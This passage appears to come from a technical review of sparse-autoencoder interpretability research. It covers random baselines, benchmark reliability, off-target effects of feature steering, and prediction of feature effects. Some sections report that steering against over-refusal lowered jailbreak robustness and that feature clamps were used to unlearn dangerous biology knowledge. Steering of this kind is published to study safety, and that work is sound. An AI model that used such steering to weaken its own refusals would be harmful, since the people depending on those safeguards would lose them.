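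The headline figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the scores for the BatchTopK SAEs show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

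The probing figure is for the frozen decoder, and the editing figure is for the soft-frozen one. With completely random directions, the editing score falls to 0.55. This score averages two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall, so 0.55 is poor. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a tie at that level is little evidence about either kind of dictionary.

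The directions in the soft-frozen baseline are also partly learned. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned component of length 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a random start being close enough to a particular true feature to reach it exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly, and the learned component could give it a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the true feature.

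With a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned component of about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68. It was 0.56 when the decoder was frozen at the same kind of random directions. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in editing over a fully random decoder.

Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, based on three training runs each. The baselines therefore don't generally match trained SAEs, but they come close enough that a good score on these tests isn't sufficient evidence of meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the baselines do well on probing because a dictionary with tens of thousands of random features will contain some that happen to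 correlate with any given concept.

The strongest objection to a wider conclusion is that a random dictionary's directions can be useful in combination. Any 2,304 random directions will almost certainly span Gemma's whole state, and the frozen dictionary has 32 times as many. RAVEL copies the values of a whole set of features, which a training procedure selects for the task, so many useless directions can combine into a useful one. Clamping changes one feature at a time, so it can't combine directions this way. Success on RAVEL, by a random dictionary or a trained one, therefore isn't evidence for or against the claim that a particular trained feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, has the right direction.

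Korznikov and colleagues also consider whether trained features are meaningful only in groups. They reply that researchers label and steer features individually, and that trained SAEs have only a modest advantage even when the classifier can use five features. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

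A dictionary can also be trained on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, a language model could describe the features of the random copies about as well as those of the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and the interpretability scores fell to roughly chance.

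The features of the random copies may come from the text. Each word appears in only a small share of texts, and random layers can preserve that pattern well enough for an SAE to find it. Consistent with this, the features of the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas those of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean SAEs fail on trained models.

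Although the experiment involved no steering, it adds a reason not to treat a clear description of a feature as evidence of its function, because the model may never have learned to compute that feature.

### Tests that don't depend on the decoder

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the tests in SAEBench, including RAVEL. One check shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature kept its activation but received another feature's direction. Clamping a feature in this SAE would push the state in an unrelated direction. Yet the SAE's interpretability score stayed at 0.79, and its accuracy on one probing test fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. These two tests use only the encoder, so they can't show whether a clamp would move the state in the right direction.

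RAVEL did detect the problem, as its score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 both for the shuffled SAE and for one with random weights throughout. This does not fully answer the concern raised by the random baselines, because Chanin's damaged SAEs had no chance to adapt. In Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs, the remaining parts learned to work with the random ones and could still reconstruct much of the state. RAVEL also normally discards the reconstruction error, so a shuffled decoder replaces the state with something close to nonsense, which would explain a score well below the 0.5 for doing nothing. RAVEL is therefore better at detecting a broken dictionary than at confirming a good one.

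Chanin advises researchers not to use two other tests in the suite, although both appear to test directly whether an ablation is clean. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained to predict, for example, profession from data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation ablates the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work.

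When the tests ablated 500 features, however, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. At the usual setting of 10 features, the spurious correlation score also fell during training for two of four SAEs. The targeted perturbation score at that setting was so small that its standard deviation across repeated runs on the same SAE was about 39% of its mean.

Chanin also ran the tests on an artificial model with 16,384 known features, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one made from the true directions. The perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the trained ones, possibly because it needs only one or two features for the unwanted attribute, so ablating 10 also removes several unrelated features. The targeted perturbation score at the usual setting had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. Both tests gave a shuffled decoder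 a score near zero, so they can detect a completely wrong dictionary, but a higher score doesn't mean that a dictionary's features are closer to the true ones.

### Random directions of the same length

A simpler control applies to a single edit. If an experiment moves the state by *v*, the researcher repeats it with a random direction *r* of length one, scaled to the length of *v*:

h′ = h + ‖v‖r

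The random edit is made at the same layer and token positions as the feature edit. If both edits change the output equally often, the feature edit provides no evidence that its direction is special. Two studies from 2026 got very different results with this control. Neither used SAE features, but the control works the same way for SAE features.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added a direction associated with one of the four possible moves to the model's state over its last 12 or so reasoning tokens. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same length, so the switches are no evidence that the move direction had a specific effect.

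The model's choice could still be changed at that point. Replacing the entire state over those tokens with one from a different decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second choice changed its answer in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was at least 95%, and more often when its confidence was lower.

The null result applies only to the directions, layers and strengths that Okcu and colleagues tried. They warn that the model may still use the information at that site. They had no direction already known to work on this model, so they couldn't easily tell whether they had chosen poor directions or whether steering can't work there. They had also chosen the site because it predicted how decided the model was, rather than which move it preferred.

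Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a much larger difference. Srivastav took the direction that best separated English from Chinese among the main directions of variation in the model's states, and added it while the model responded to English text. Adding it at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for random directions and 89.0% with no edit.

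This rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would have switched the language. The control was less clear for Llama 3.2 1B, where random directions also caused some drift between languages in late layers. In that case, only the difference between the effects of the two edits is evidence of an effect specific to the language direction.

However, the result doesn't establish how Qwen normally chooses a language. The push was five times the average difference between English and Chinese states along that direction. When Srivastav instead removed the direction's contribution in the early and middle layers, the model kept writing Chinese, so the direction can control the language at layers where the model doesn't seem to depend on it. Removing the contribution in the last layer cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 17.6%.

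A random direction is also an easy baseline to beat, as the dispute over GPT-2's reconstruction errors showed. The decoder directions of other features, or differences between real states, would make a harder comparison. Even then, a successful edit doesn't prove that its direction is exactly right. In a state with 2,048 dimensions, like Qwen's, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 to the true one. A direction with a similarity of only 0.5 would push the state more than 20 times as far along the true direction as a random one would, and could pass the test easily even though most of the edit was in other directions.

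## Measured off-target effects

A comparison with random directions can show that an edit's direction matters for the intended behavior, but not what else the edit changes. Researchers began to measure these off-target effects in 2024, soon after the Golden Gate demonstration. An edit can cause such an effect directly, as in a fat-hand intervention, or through the change in the target. A change in a test score doesn't show which occurred.

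### Early results from Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, steering with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. It measured general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and medical knowledge with PubMedQA. For all 29 features, accuracy fell little at strengths between −5 and 5 but sharply outside that range.

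This doesn't mean that every feature is useful within the range. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that accuracy might hold up because the features have little effect of any kind. But some clearly had an effect. Raising the strength of an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points.

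The same feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. Another feature, active on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although it wasn't necessarily active on text about age.

The immigration result could arise because the two opinions often occur together in the training text, so that a model that adopts one may adopt the other. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic used written prompts instead of steering and found comparable off-target effects on questions about abortion and immigration, which is some evidence for this explanation. A prompt doesn't push the state along the feature's decoder direction, so a side effect that also occurs with prompts is less likely to be an accident of that direction. The age bias result is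 harder to interpret. The feature may represent awareness of bias in general, in which case its label is too narrow and the effect on age bias isn't off-target.

Researchers may also want a broad effect. Raising the strength of a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. All these figures are somewhat noisy because the researchers estimated the model's answer probabilities from ten samples per question.

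In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They found candidate features in the model's refusal to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that increased refusals most consistently, and clamped it to 10 or 12.

| | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
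|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusals in the table are for one of the two sets of prompts the researchers used. They added the reconstruction error back, so the losses don't come from deleting it.

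The increase in refusals of safe prompts is probably mediated by the model's stronger tendency to refuse. Refusals don't explain the losses in knowledge and math, because O'Brien and colleagues found none on those tests. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. When they clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead, some of the losses were larger, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

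The philosophy result suggests that the damage doesn't come from a special connection between refusal and arithmetic. A system prompt about safety also increased refusals of unsafe prompts, though by much less, to 69.5%, and it didn't lower the math score. A method that increases the model's attention to the system prompt raised refusals to 91.6% but lowered the MMLU score to 56.3%, so large losses aren't unique to SAE features.

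These results still don't prove that the clamp was fat-handed. The feature may have been the only variable that the clamp changed directly, but holding it at a high value on every token could disrupt later layers that normally receive that value only occasionally. The damage would then be a real effect of the feature, but weak evidence of what the feature does at natural strengths.

### Unintended changes in radiology reports

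Benchmark scores can miss changes in what a model writes. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a middle layer, selected features with reliable descriptions, and steered the model by adding 10 times a feature's decoder direction at every token. Another language model compared the steered and original reports for 7,906 X-ray studies and scored how much each report had changed on the intended subject and on everything else.

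Overall, steering produced more off-target than on-target changes. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. About 35% of reports across all features didn't change noticeably. For at least three features, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones. One of these features was for notes that a doctor had reported findings by telephone. In one example, steering with it added a collapsed lung and fluid around the left lung to the report, but no mention of a telephone call.

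Some side effects follow real medical patterns. Steering with a feature for fluid around the lungs made the model also mention partial lung collapse in one report, and the two conditions often occur together. This could be a mediated effect, because writing about one condition may make the model more likely to mention the other. Bouzid and colleagues report that most off-target changes had no such explanation.

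But the scoring method may exaggerate the imbalance. If the original report is only a statement that nothing has changed and the steered one describes the lungs in detail, the new detail counts as off-target. If the original already describes fluid around both lungs, the feature for fluid can add little, so successful steering produces no on-target change. The judge also gets only the finished reports. An early change of wording can affect every sentence after it, so two findings that changed in the same report needn't have separate causes inside the model. Finding out how much of the off-target change is specific to these features would require the same scores for random directions of the same length.

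### How many later features change

Duan measured side effects inside the model instead of in generated text. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the final token of short Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was strongly active and some where it was inactive.

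The first measure, stability, is how consistently an edit changes the output. For each passage *i*, let Δℓᵢ be the change in the model's logits for all possible next tokens, and let *m* be the average of these changes over N passages. Then

stability = (1/N) Σᵢ |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

A value of 1 means every change lies along the same line. Duan also used a signed version, which omits the absolute value. Suppose an edit raises one logit by 3 in one passage, lowers it by 1 in another, and changes no other logits. The average change is +1, so the cosines between it and the two changes are 1 and −1. Absolute stability is 1 because the edit always affects the same logit, while signed stability is 0 because the opposite cosines cancel.

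The second measure, collateral spread, counts how many features of a second SAE, in a later layer, change by more than 0.05. Let Δuᵢⱼ be the change in later feature *j* on passage *i*. To avoid penalizing an edit merely for having a large effect, Duan divides the average count by the average size of the change in the logits:

collateral per effect = average number of features with |Δuᵢⱼ| > 0.05 ÷ average ‖Δℓᵢ‖

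(Duan also adds a small constant to the denominator.) The count covers a fixed set of later features that are often active.

Edits were much less consistent in the larger models. In tests on new passages, groups of features had an average absolute stability of 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia and 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2, but only 0.17 to 0.22 in Gemma and Llama. If the 256 passages used for the larger models had produced changes of equal length at right angles to one another, stability would have been 1/√256, or about 0.06. So the edits had some consistent effect in Gemma and Llama, but most of each change depended on the passage.

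These edits were small. In Llama, the logit change had a typical length of about 12.8, or about 0.04 per logit if spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The measurements therefore don't cover the much stronger edits researchers use to change what a model writes.

Duan's main question was whether researchers could forecast side effects without running the edit. The forecasts use statistics such as how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles its neighbors', how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction would affect the logits if nothing in between changed it. The rank correlations between forecasts and measurements were moderate:

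| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed stability | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Number of later features changed | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

These forecasts were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. Duan tested their practical value by ranking features that had been left out of the fitting and comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom. In Llama, the features forecast to be cleaner had about a quarter less collateral per effect (0.209 against 0.281) but were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but had no less collateral. In GPT-2, they were better on both measures, although the collateral result was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, they had only about 4% less collateral and were no more stable.

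The best single predictor of how many later features changed also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was the similarity of neighboring decoder directions (correlation 0.47), and in Llama it was the direct effect on the logits (0.46). Fat-hand edits should produce the GPT-2 result, because a push along one direction also moves the state along similar directions. But features with similar directions may also represent related concepts that influence the same later features, so the correlation isn't strong evidence of fat-hand edits.

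Collateral spread can't distinguish changes caused by the clamped feature's influence on later features from changes caused by the edit directly altering something else. A feature whose only role is to influence fifty later features would have a high count even if the edit changed nothing else directly. Dividing by the effect on the logits adjusts for the size of the effect, but doesn't separate the two causes.

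### Stronger edits

*ScopeSAE* tested how side effects grow when the strength of an edit doubles from 10 to 20. One measure divides the steered model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, by the original model's, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. Doubling the strength multiplied this ratio by 1.60 for the paper's own SAE, 1.67 for ReLU and Gated SAEs, 1.98 for RouteSAE and 4.34 for TopK.

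The paper concludes that side effects grow roughly in proportion to strength for its SAE, but the multiplier alone isn't enough to show this. A perplexity ratio is multiplied by 1.6 whether it rises from 1.6 to 2.56 or from 1.05 to 1.68. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the added loss doubles in the first case but grows more than tenfold in the second. The same nominal strength also may not produce equally large edits in every SAE, because the paper's own SAE edits different layers at different tokens and rescales each edit to the existing state there.

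Another experiment in the paper is more useful for interpreting side effects, because it both amplified and suppressed features. The researchers identified features that were more active on helpful responses than on harmful ones, and asked GPT-4o whether it preferred the steered or the original response. With the TopK SAE, GPT-4o preferred the steered response in 26% of cases when the features were amplified and 34% when they were suppressed. Both edits made the responses worse, so much of the effect must have been general disruption. With the paper's SAE, it preferred the steered response in 62.5% of cases after amplification and 35.0% after suppression, as one would expect if the features made responses more helpful.

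A researcher can measure this kind of disruption directly by running an edit *v* and its reverse:

[F(h + v) + F(h − v)] / 2 − F(h)

As before, *F* is a measure of the output. The result is zero if reversing the edit exactly reverses its effect. A nonzero result is damage or benefit that the edit causes in either direction. The check requires only one extra run per prompt, but it can't show whether the reversible part of the effect came through the target.

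### General, control and robust specificity

Whether an edit seems precise also depends on which other behaviors the researchers test. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as math.
- **Control specificity:** the edit preserves behavior closely related to the target.
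- **Robust specificity:** the edit still preserves that related behavior under unusual conditions, such as an attempt to trick the model.

In these terms, the clamped Phi-3 Mini lacked general specificity because it got worse at math, and it lacked control specificity because it refused many safe prompts.

Goyal and Daumé studied the opposite goal, stopping models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They left out SAE features, citing evidence that these steer models less well and that SAEs often lack a clear refusal feature. Their results therefore illustrate how to test an edit but don't measure how precise SAE edits are.

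Most methods reduced unnecessary refusals with little loss of general ability. On plainly harmful requests, safety scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by −0.10 to +0.05. The researchers had designed the edits to preserve refusals of harmful requests, but when they put a jailbreak prompt in front of the same kind of request, steering lowered the safety score in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 0.05 to 0.30. The largest fall was in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.55 to 0.25.

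A perfectly clean edit could have the same result. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal score is above zero, and the edit lowers this score by 1 and changes nothing else.

| Request | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 0.5 (refuses) | −0.5 (complies) |
| Plainly harmful | 4 (refuses) | 3 (refuses) |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 0.6 (refuses) | −0.4 (complies) |

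The added vulnerability is an ordinary consequence of lowering the refusal score and appears only in requests that were already close to the threshold. Goyal and Daumé's data are consistent with this explanation. Jailbreak prompts moved the models' states for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones, and the methods that most reduced unnecessary refusals often weakened safety most. So even a serious side effect isn't evidence of a fat-hand edit, because the target may have been the wrong thing to change.

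### How to tell a fat hand from an ordinary consequence

An apparent off-target effect may mean that the feature was mislabeled, so researchers should check the label first. Ronge and colleagues studied a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that an automated method had labeled "references to coffee". When they steered strongly against it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature is active on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin", so suppressing "coffin" was a direct effect of steering against it, and the label was wrong.

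Other surprising effects can be explained by what usually comes next in a text. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on the names of months, but editing it made the model write the digits of years. The feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a natural continuation, so the digits are probably a mediated effect. The same edit most increased a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning, and the usual order of text doesn't explain that increase.

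When the label and the context don't settle the matter, researchers can hold other features fixed while they edit the target. For the gender bias feature, they could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model without an edit and record the activations of features related to age.
2. Add the gender bias edit, run the SAE's encoder again on the edited state, and check whether the age features have already changed at that same point in the model.
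3. If they have, add a correction that returns them to their recorded values without changing the gender bias feature, and run the rest of the model.
4. Compare the age bias score with and without the correction.

The second step depends on where the age features change. At the point of the edit, no later layer has processed the change to the gender bias feature, so if an age feature has already changed there, the edit must have changed it directly. If the correction then removes the increase in age bias, the original edit was fat-handed with respect to age. If age features change only in later layers, the change to the gender bias feature may have caused those changes. Holding the age features fixed in a later layer would show whether the increase in age bias depends on them, but not whether it started with the gender bias feature.

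The correction can't hold every other feature fixed, because an SAE has more features than the state has dimensions. Researchers have to decide which features matter enough to hold fixed, and the later layers may use a quantity that isn't in the dictionary. A side effect that survives the correction could still have come from a feature that wasn't held fixed or from a quantity missing from the dictionary.

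A second test is to raise the target by the same amount in a different way. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two edits set feature 1 to the same value but only one changed the later unit, so feature 1's new value wasn't enough to cause that change. A side effect that appears however the target is raised is more likely to come from the target itself. Anthropic's comparison with prompts is an informal version of this test, although the researchers didn't match the activations produced by the prompts and the edits.

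None of the studies of off-target effects described so far reports holding other features fixed in this way. O'Brien and colleagues left the other activations unchanged when they overwrote the refusal feature, but any clamp on a single feature does that, and the edited state can still give different readings. Duan measured the later features but let them change. These studies establish that off-target effects are common and sometimes larger than the intended ones, but they don't establish how many come from fat-hand edits.

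### Narrower edits

Researchers have also tried to reduce side effects by changing the direction of the edit, the contexts where it applies, or how much of a feature it removes.

#### Choosing a better direction

Chalnev and colleagues replaced the feature's decoder direction with a learned one. They generated text with a steered model, fed the text back through the model, and measured how much the average activation of each SAE feature differed from its value on unsteered text. After doing this for 50,000 steering vectors, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the changes *y* from the vector *x*:

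y = xM + b

Column Mⱼ of the matrix M is the direction that most increases feature *j* under this formula. The vector *b* holds the changes that the formula predicts whatever the steering vector is. To increase feature *j* while working against those general changes, the researchers used

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and then scaled the result to length one. They tested it on nine subjects, multiplying a score for the intended subject by a score for coherence. The learned directions had an average best score of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the original decoder directions. For London, the original direction never made the model mention the city, and scored 0.006. The learned one scored 0.54, though at very high strengths it wrote only about London fashion shows and art exhibitions.

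The method's main drawback is the amount of training data it needs. If the researchers generated as much text for each of the 50,000 vectors as they did in their initial measurements (896 samples of 32 tokens), the total would be about 1.4 billion tokens. The method also can't target a concept that has no feature in the SAE.

Successful steering with a learned direction doesn't show that the original feature has the same effect, since the researchers chose the new direction because they expected it to produce the result they wanted. But if steering with the learned direction can make the model write coherently about London, then the original feature's failure to do so wasn't an unavoidable result of steering toward that subject.

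#### Editing only in some contexts

An edit has no effect on prompts that don't trigger it. To remove dangerous biological knowledge, Farrell and colleagues had clamped features to negative values only where those features were active. In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to make this more selective in Gemma 2 2B by raising the activation needed to trigger the clamp. In a second version, any of ten features associated with dangerous biology could trigger an edit to a different feature, labeled as related to refusal.

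| | Dangerous biology | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Clamp with a higher threshold | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamp on the refusal feature | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Retraining the model (RMU) | 31.5% | 58.3% |

Both clamps removed nearly all the measured knowledge (guessing would give 25% accuracy), but they also reduced accuracy on subjects such as history and geography, whereas retraining did not.

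The condition limits where the side effects occur, but not what the edit does once triggered. If the vector is fat-handed, it is just as fat-handed on biology questions as it would be elsewhere. The second version is particularly weak evidence about the feature it edits. The researchers clamped the refusal feature to −500, which one might expect to make the model refuse less and answer more. Instead, the model lost almost all its ability to answer questions about dangerous biology. The edit may simply have disrupted the model on those questions. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the edited model with text designed to recover one of the answers, it produced gibberish.

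Comparing different prompts would also be misleading, because the prompt's biology content determines whether the edit happens. Woodward's third condition, M3, rules out this mistake. Researchers can avoid it by running each prompt with and without the edit.

#### Removing only part of a feature

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the edit with the activation. Their method estimates the probability *p* that an activation *z* came from the concept they want to remove rather than from other concepts, then replaces *z* with (1 − *p*)*z*. An activation of 10 becomes 1 if *p* is 0.9 and 5 if *p* is 0.5. The method leaves activations far outside the concept's usual range unchanged.

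Selectivity here is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. With one SAE for Gemma 2 2B on a news classification task, selectivity was 0.601 for partial suppression and 0.602 for setting the features to zero, but partial suppression raised perplexity by 0.23, compared with 4.76 for zeroing. On a part-of-speech task, selectivity was 0.30 for partial suppression and 0 for zeroing, which means zeroing reduced accuracy on the other categories as much, on average, as on the target. In all 25 comparisons on Gemma, partial suppression raised perplexity less than any of the four alternatives.

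The method requires labeled examples of the target concept and of the concepts to preserve, and an estimate of how each feature's activations vary for each concept. More precise estimates require more computing power. Fereidouni and colleagues also suppress many features at once, so the results don't show what any single feature does.

This is a soft intervention whose strength depends on a correlation between activations and labels. It makes large edits where an activation is a good sign of the concept and small ones where it is ambiguous. That is sensible for removing a concept, but the result then depends on how well the researchers can detect the concept as well as on what the features cause.

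#### Better control without better evidence

A narrower edit can hide part of a feature's effect. In the earlier algebra, an edit that also holds W fixed has only X's direct effect on Y, *a*, instead of the total effect, *a* + *bc*. An engineer may want exactly that, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know everything that changing X does. For example, a direction that made Gemma write about months without ever adding a year might be more useful than the original feature's direction, but it would remove the effect from which Chalnev and colleagues learned what the original direction does.

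## Whether a feature's effect is stable and predictable

Editing a feature can have side effects, and its main effect may also vary from prompt to prompt, even though a name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" suggests that the effect is much the same in every context. If it does vary, a researcher who has tested a feature on twenty prompts needs some way to predict its effect on the next one, whether from the feature's activations, its label or the model's weights.

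### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang and colleagues designed a procedure called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to check whether removing a feature changes the model's output in the same way each time. It has four steps:

1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active.
2. In each context, set the feature to zero and run the rest of the model. (Both this run and the baseline use the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original state.)
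3. Record the change in the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma 2.
4. Scale each change to length one, so that only its direction matters, and compare the directions.

For *n* contexts with directions v₁ to vₙ, the main measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

C = Σᵢ≠ₖ vᵢ · vₖ / (n(n − 1))

C is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes have nothing in common. Hoang and colleagues classify a feature as having a single direction if C is at least 0.8, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 37 degrees. If a feature fails this test, they look for looser patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but point in either direction, or effects that all fit within a few dimensions. They don't label features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

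They applied the procedure to two groups of features from three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The first group came from the RAVEL test, and its features help make the model place a city in a different country. The second came from four tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In one, the model reads that every "storpist" is a "stopin" and must apply the rule to a new name. In the other three, it copies from a random sequence of words, labels lists by trigger words, and translates words after seeing examples. Features in the second group had to be active on at least 90% of a task's examples.

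| Shape of the effects | Features tied to facts | Features tied to copying, rules and translation |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Another simple pattern | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No defined shape | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

The table adds up the results for the three SAEs and leaves out features with too few contexts. Most features in both groups didn't meet the conditions for any of the shapes, including the diffuse one, so the table doesn't show what their effects look like, though they all failed the test for a single direction.

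The features in the second group matter to the model even though their effects vary. On the trigger-word task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the effects vary because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. A feature that helps the model copy a word should support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effects on the logits differ in direction, although it does the same job in both prompts. A better test would measure the logit of whichever word the model is supposed to copy.

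Comparing changes across the whole vocabulary can also hide a reliable effect on one word. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 5 and randomly raises or lowers each of the other 256,000 logits by about 0.02. The random changes together have a length of about 0.02 × √256,000 ≈ 10, so the cosine similarity between the effects of two removals is about 25/(25 + 102), or 0.2. This feature would fail the test badly, although its effect on "France" never varies. Duan's stability scores, which were also low in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, have the same limitation.

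The difference between the two groups may be smaller than it looks. A feature that is active on 90% of examples easily reaches all 64 contexts, while a fact feature can be included with only eight. Any eight directions fit within eight dimensions, which is few enough to count as "a few" under this procedure. A fact feature with only eight contexts could therefore appear in the second row of the table even if its effects had nothing in common. This problem doesn't affect the finding that single-direction effects are rare, but that finding comes from one layer of one model.

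### Predicting an effect from activations

An effect that varies could still be predictable on each prompt. Guo and colleagues start by defining exactly what they want to predict. Let *h* now stand for the model's state at every token position after the first, Δ(h) for the change an edit makes to it, and ∇F(h) for the gradient of the output measure *F*. Their target, which they call the *intervention attribution*, is

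α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

The first-order effect of an edit is the effect it would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate as the edit grew to its full size.

Observed activations can't determine the effect of an edit that moves a state outside the range of natural variation. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the second is always 1 on natural prompts. The functions F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and G(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 100(x₂ − 1) then give identical outputs on every natural prompt. But raising the second coordinate by 1 has no effect on F and raises G by 100. The same problem arises if only part of the average edit lies outside the natural variation.

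Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups that shared a task, answer and length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences between states spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. They note that states in general may vary in more dimensions. With more prompts, the natural variation might cover the edit, but predictions from activations could still be wrong for other reasons.

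To study those reasons, they use a *probe*, a linear regression of the output on how far the state at the final token lies along a feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average edit along that direction gives a predicted effect, ρ. Their main theorem splits the probe's error into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* arises because the probe measures how the output differs between prompts, whereas the effect of a small edit depends on the output's slope at each prompt. Suppose half the prompts have a state of 0 and half have 10, and the output rises from 0 to 1 near a state of 5 but is flat elsewhere. The probe's slope is 0.1, but the gradient is zero at both states, so a small edit doesn't change the output.

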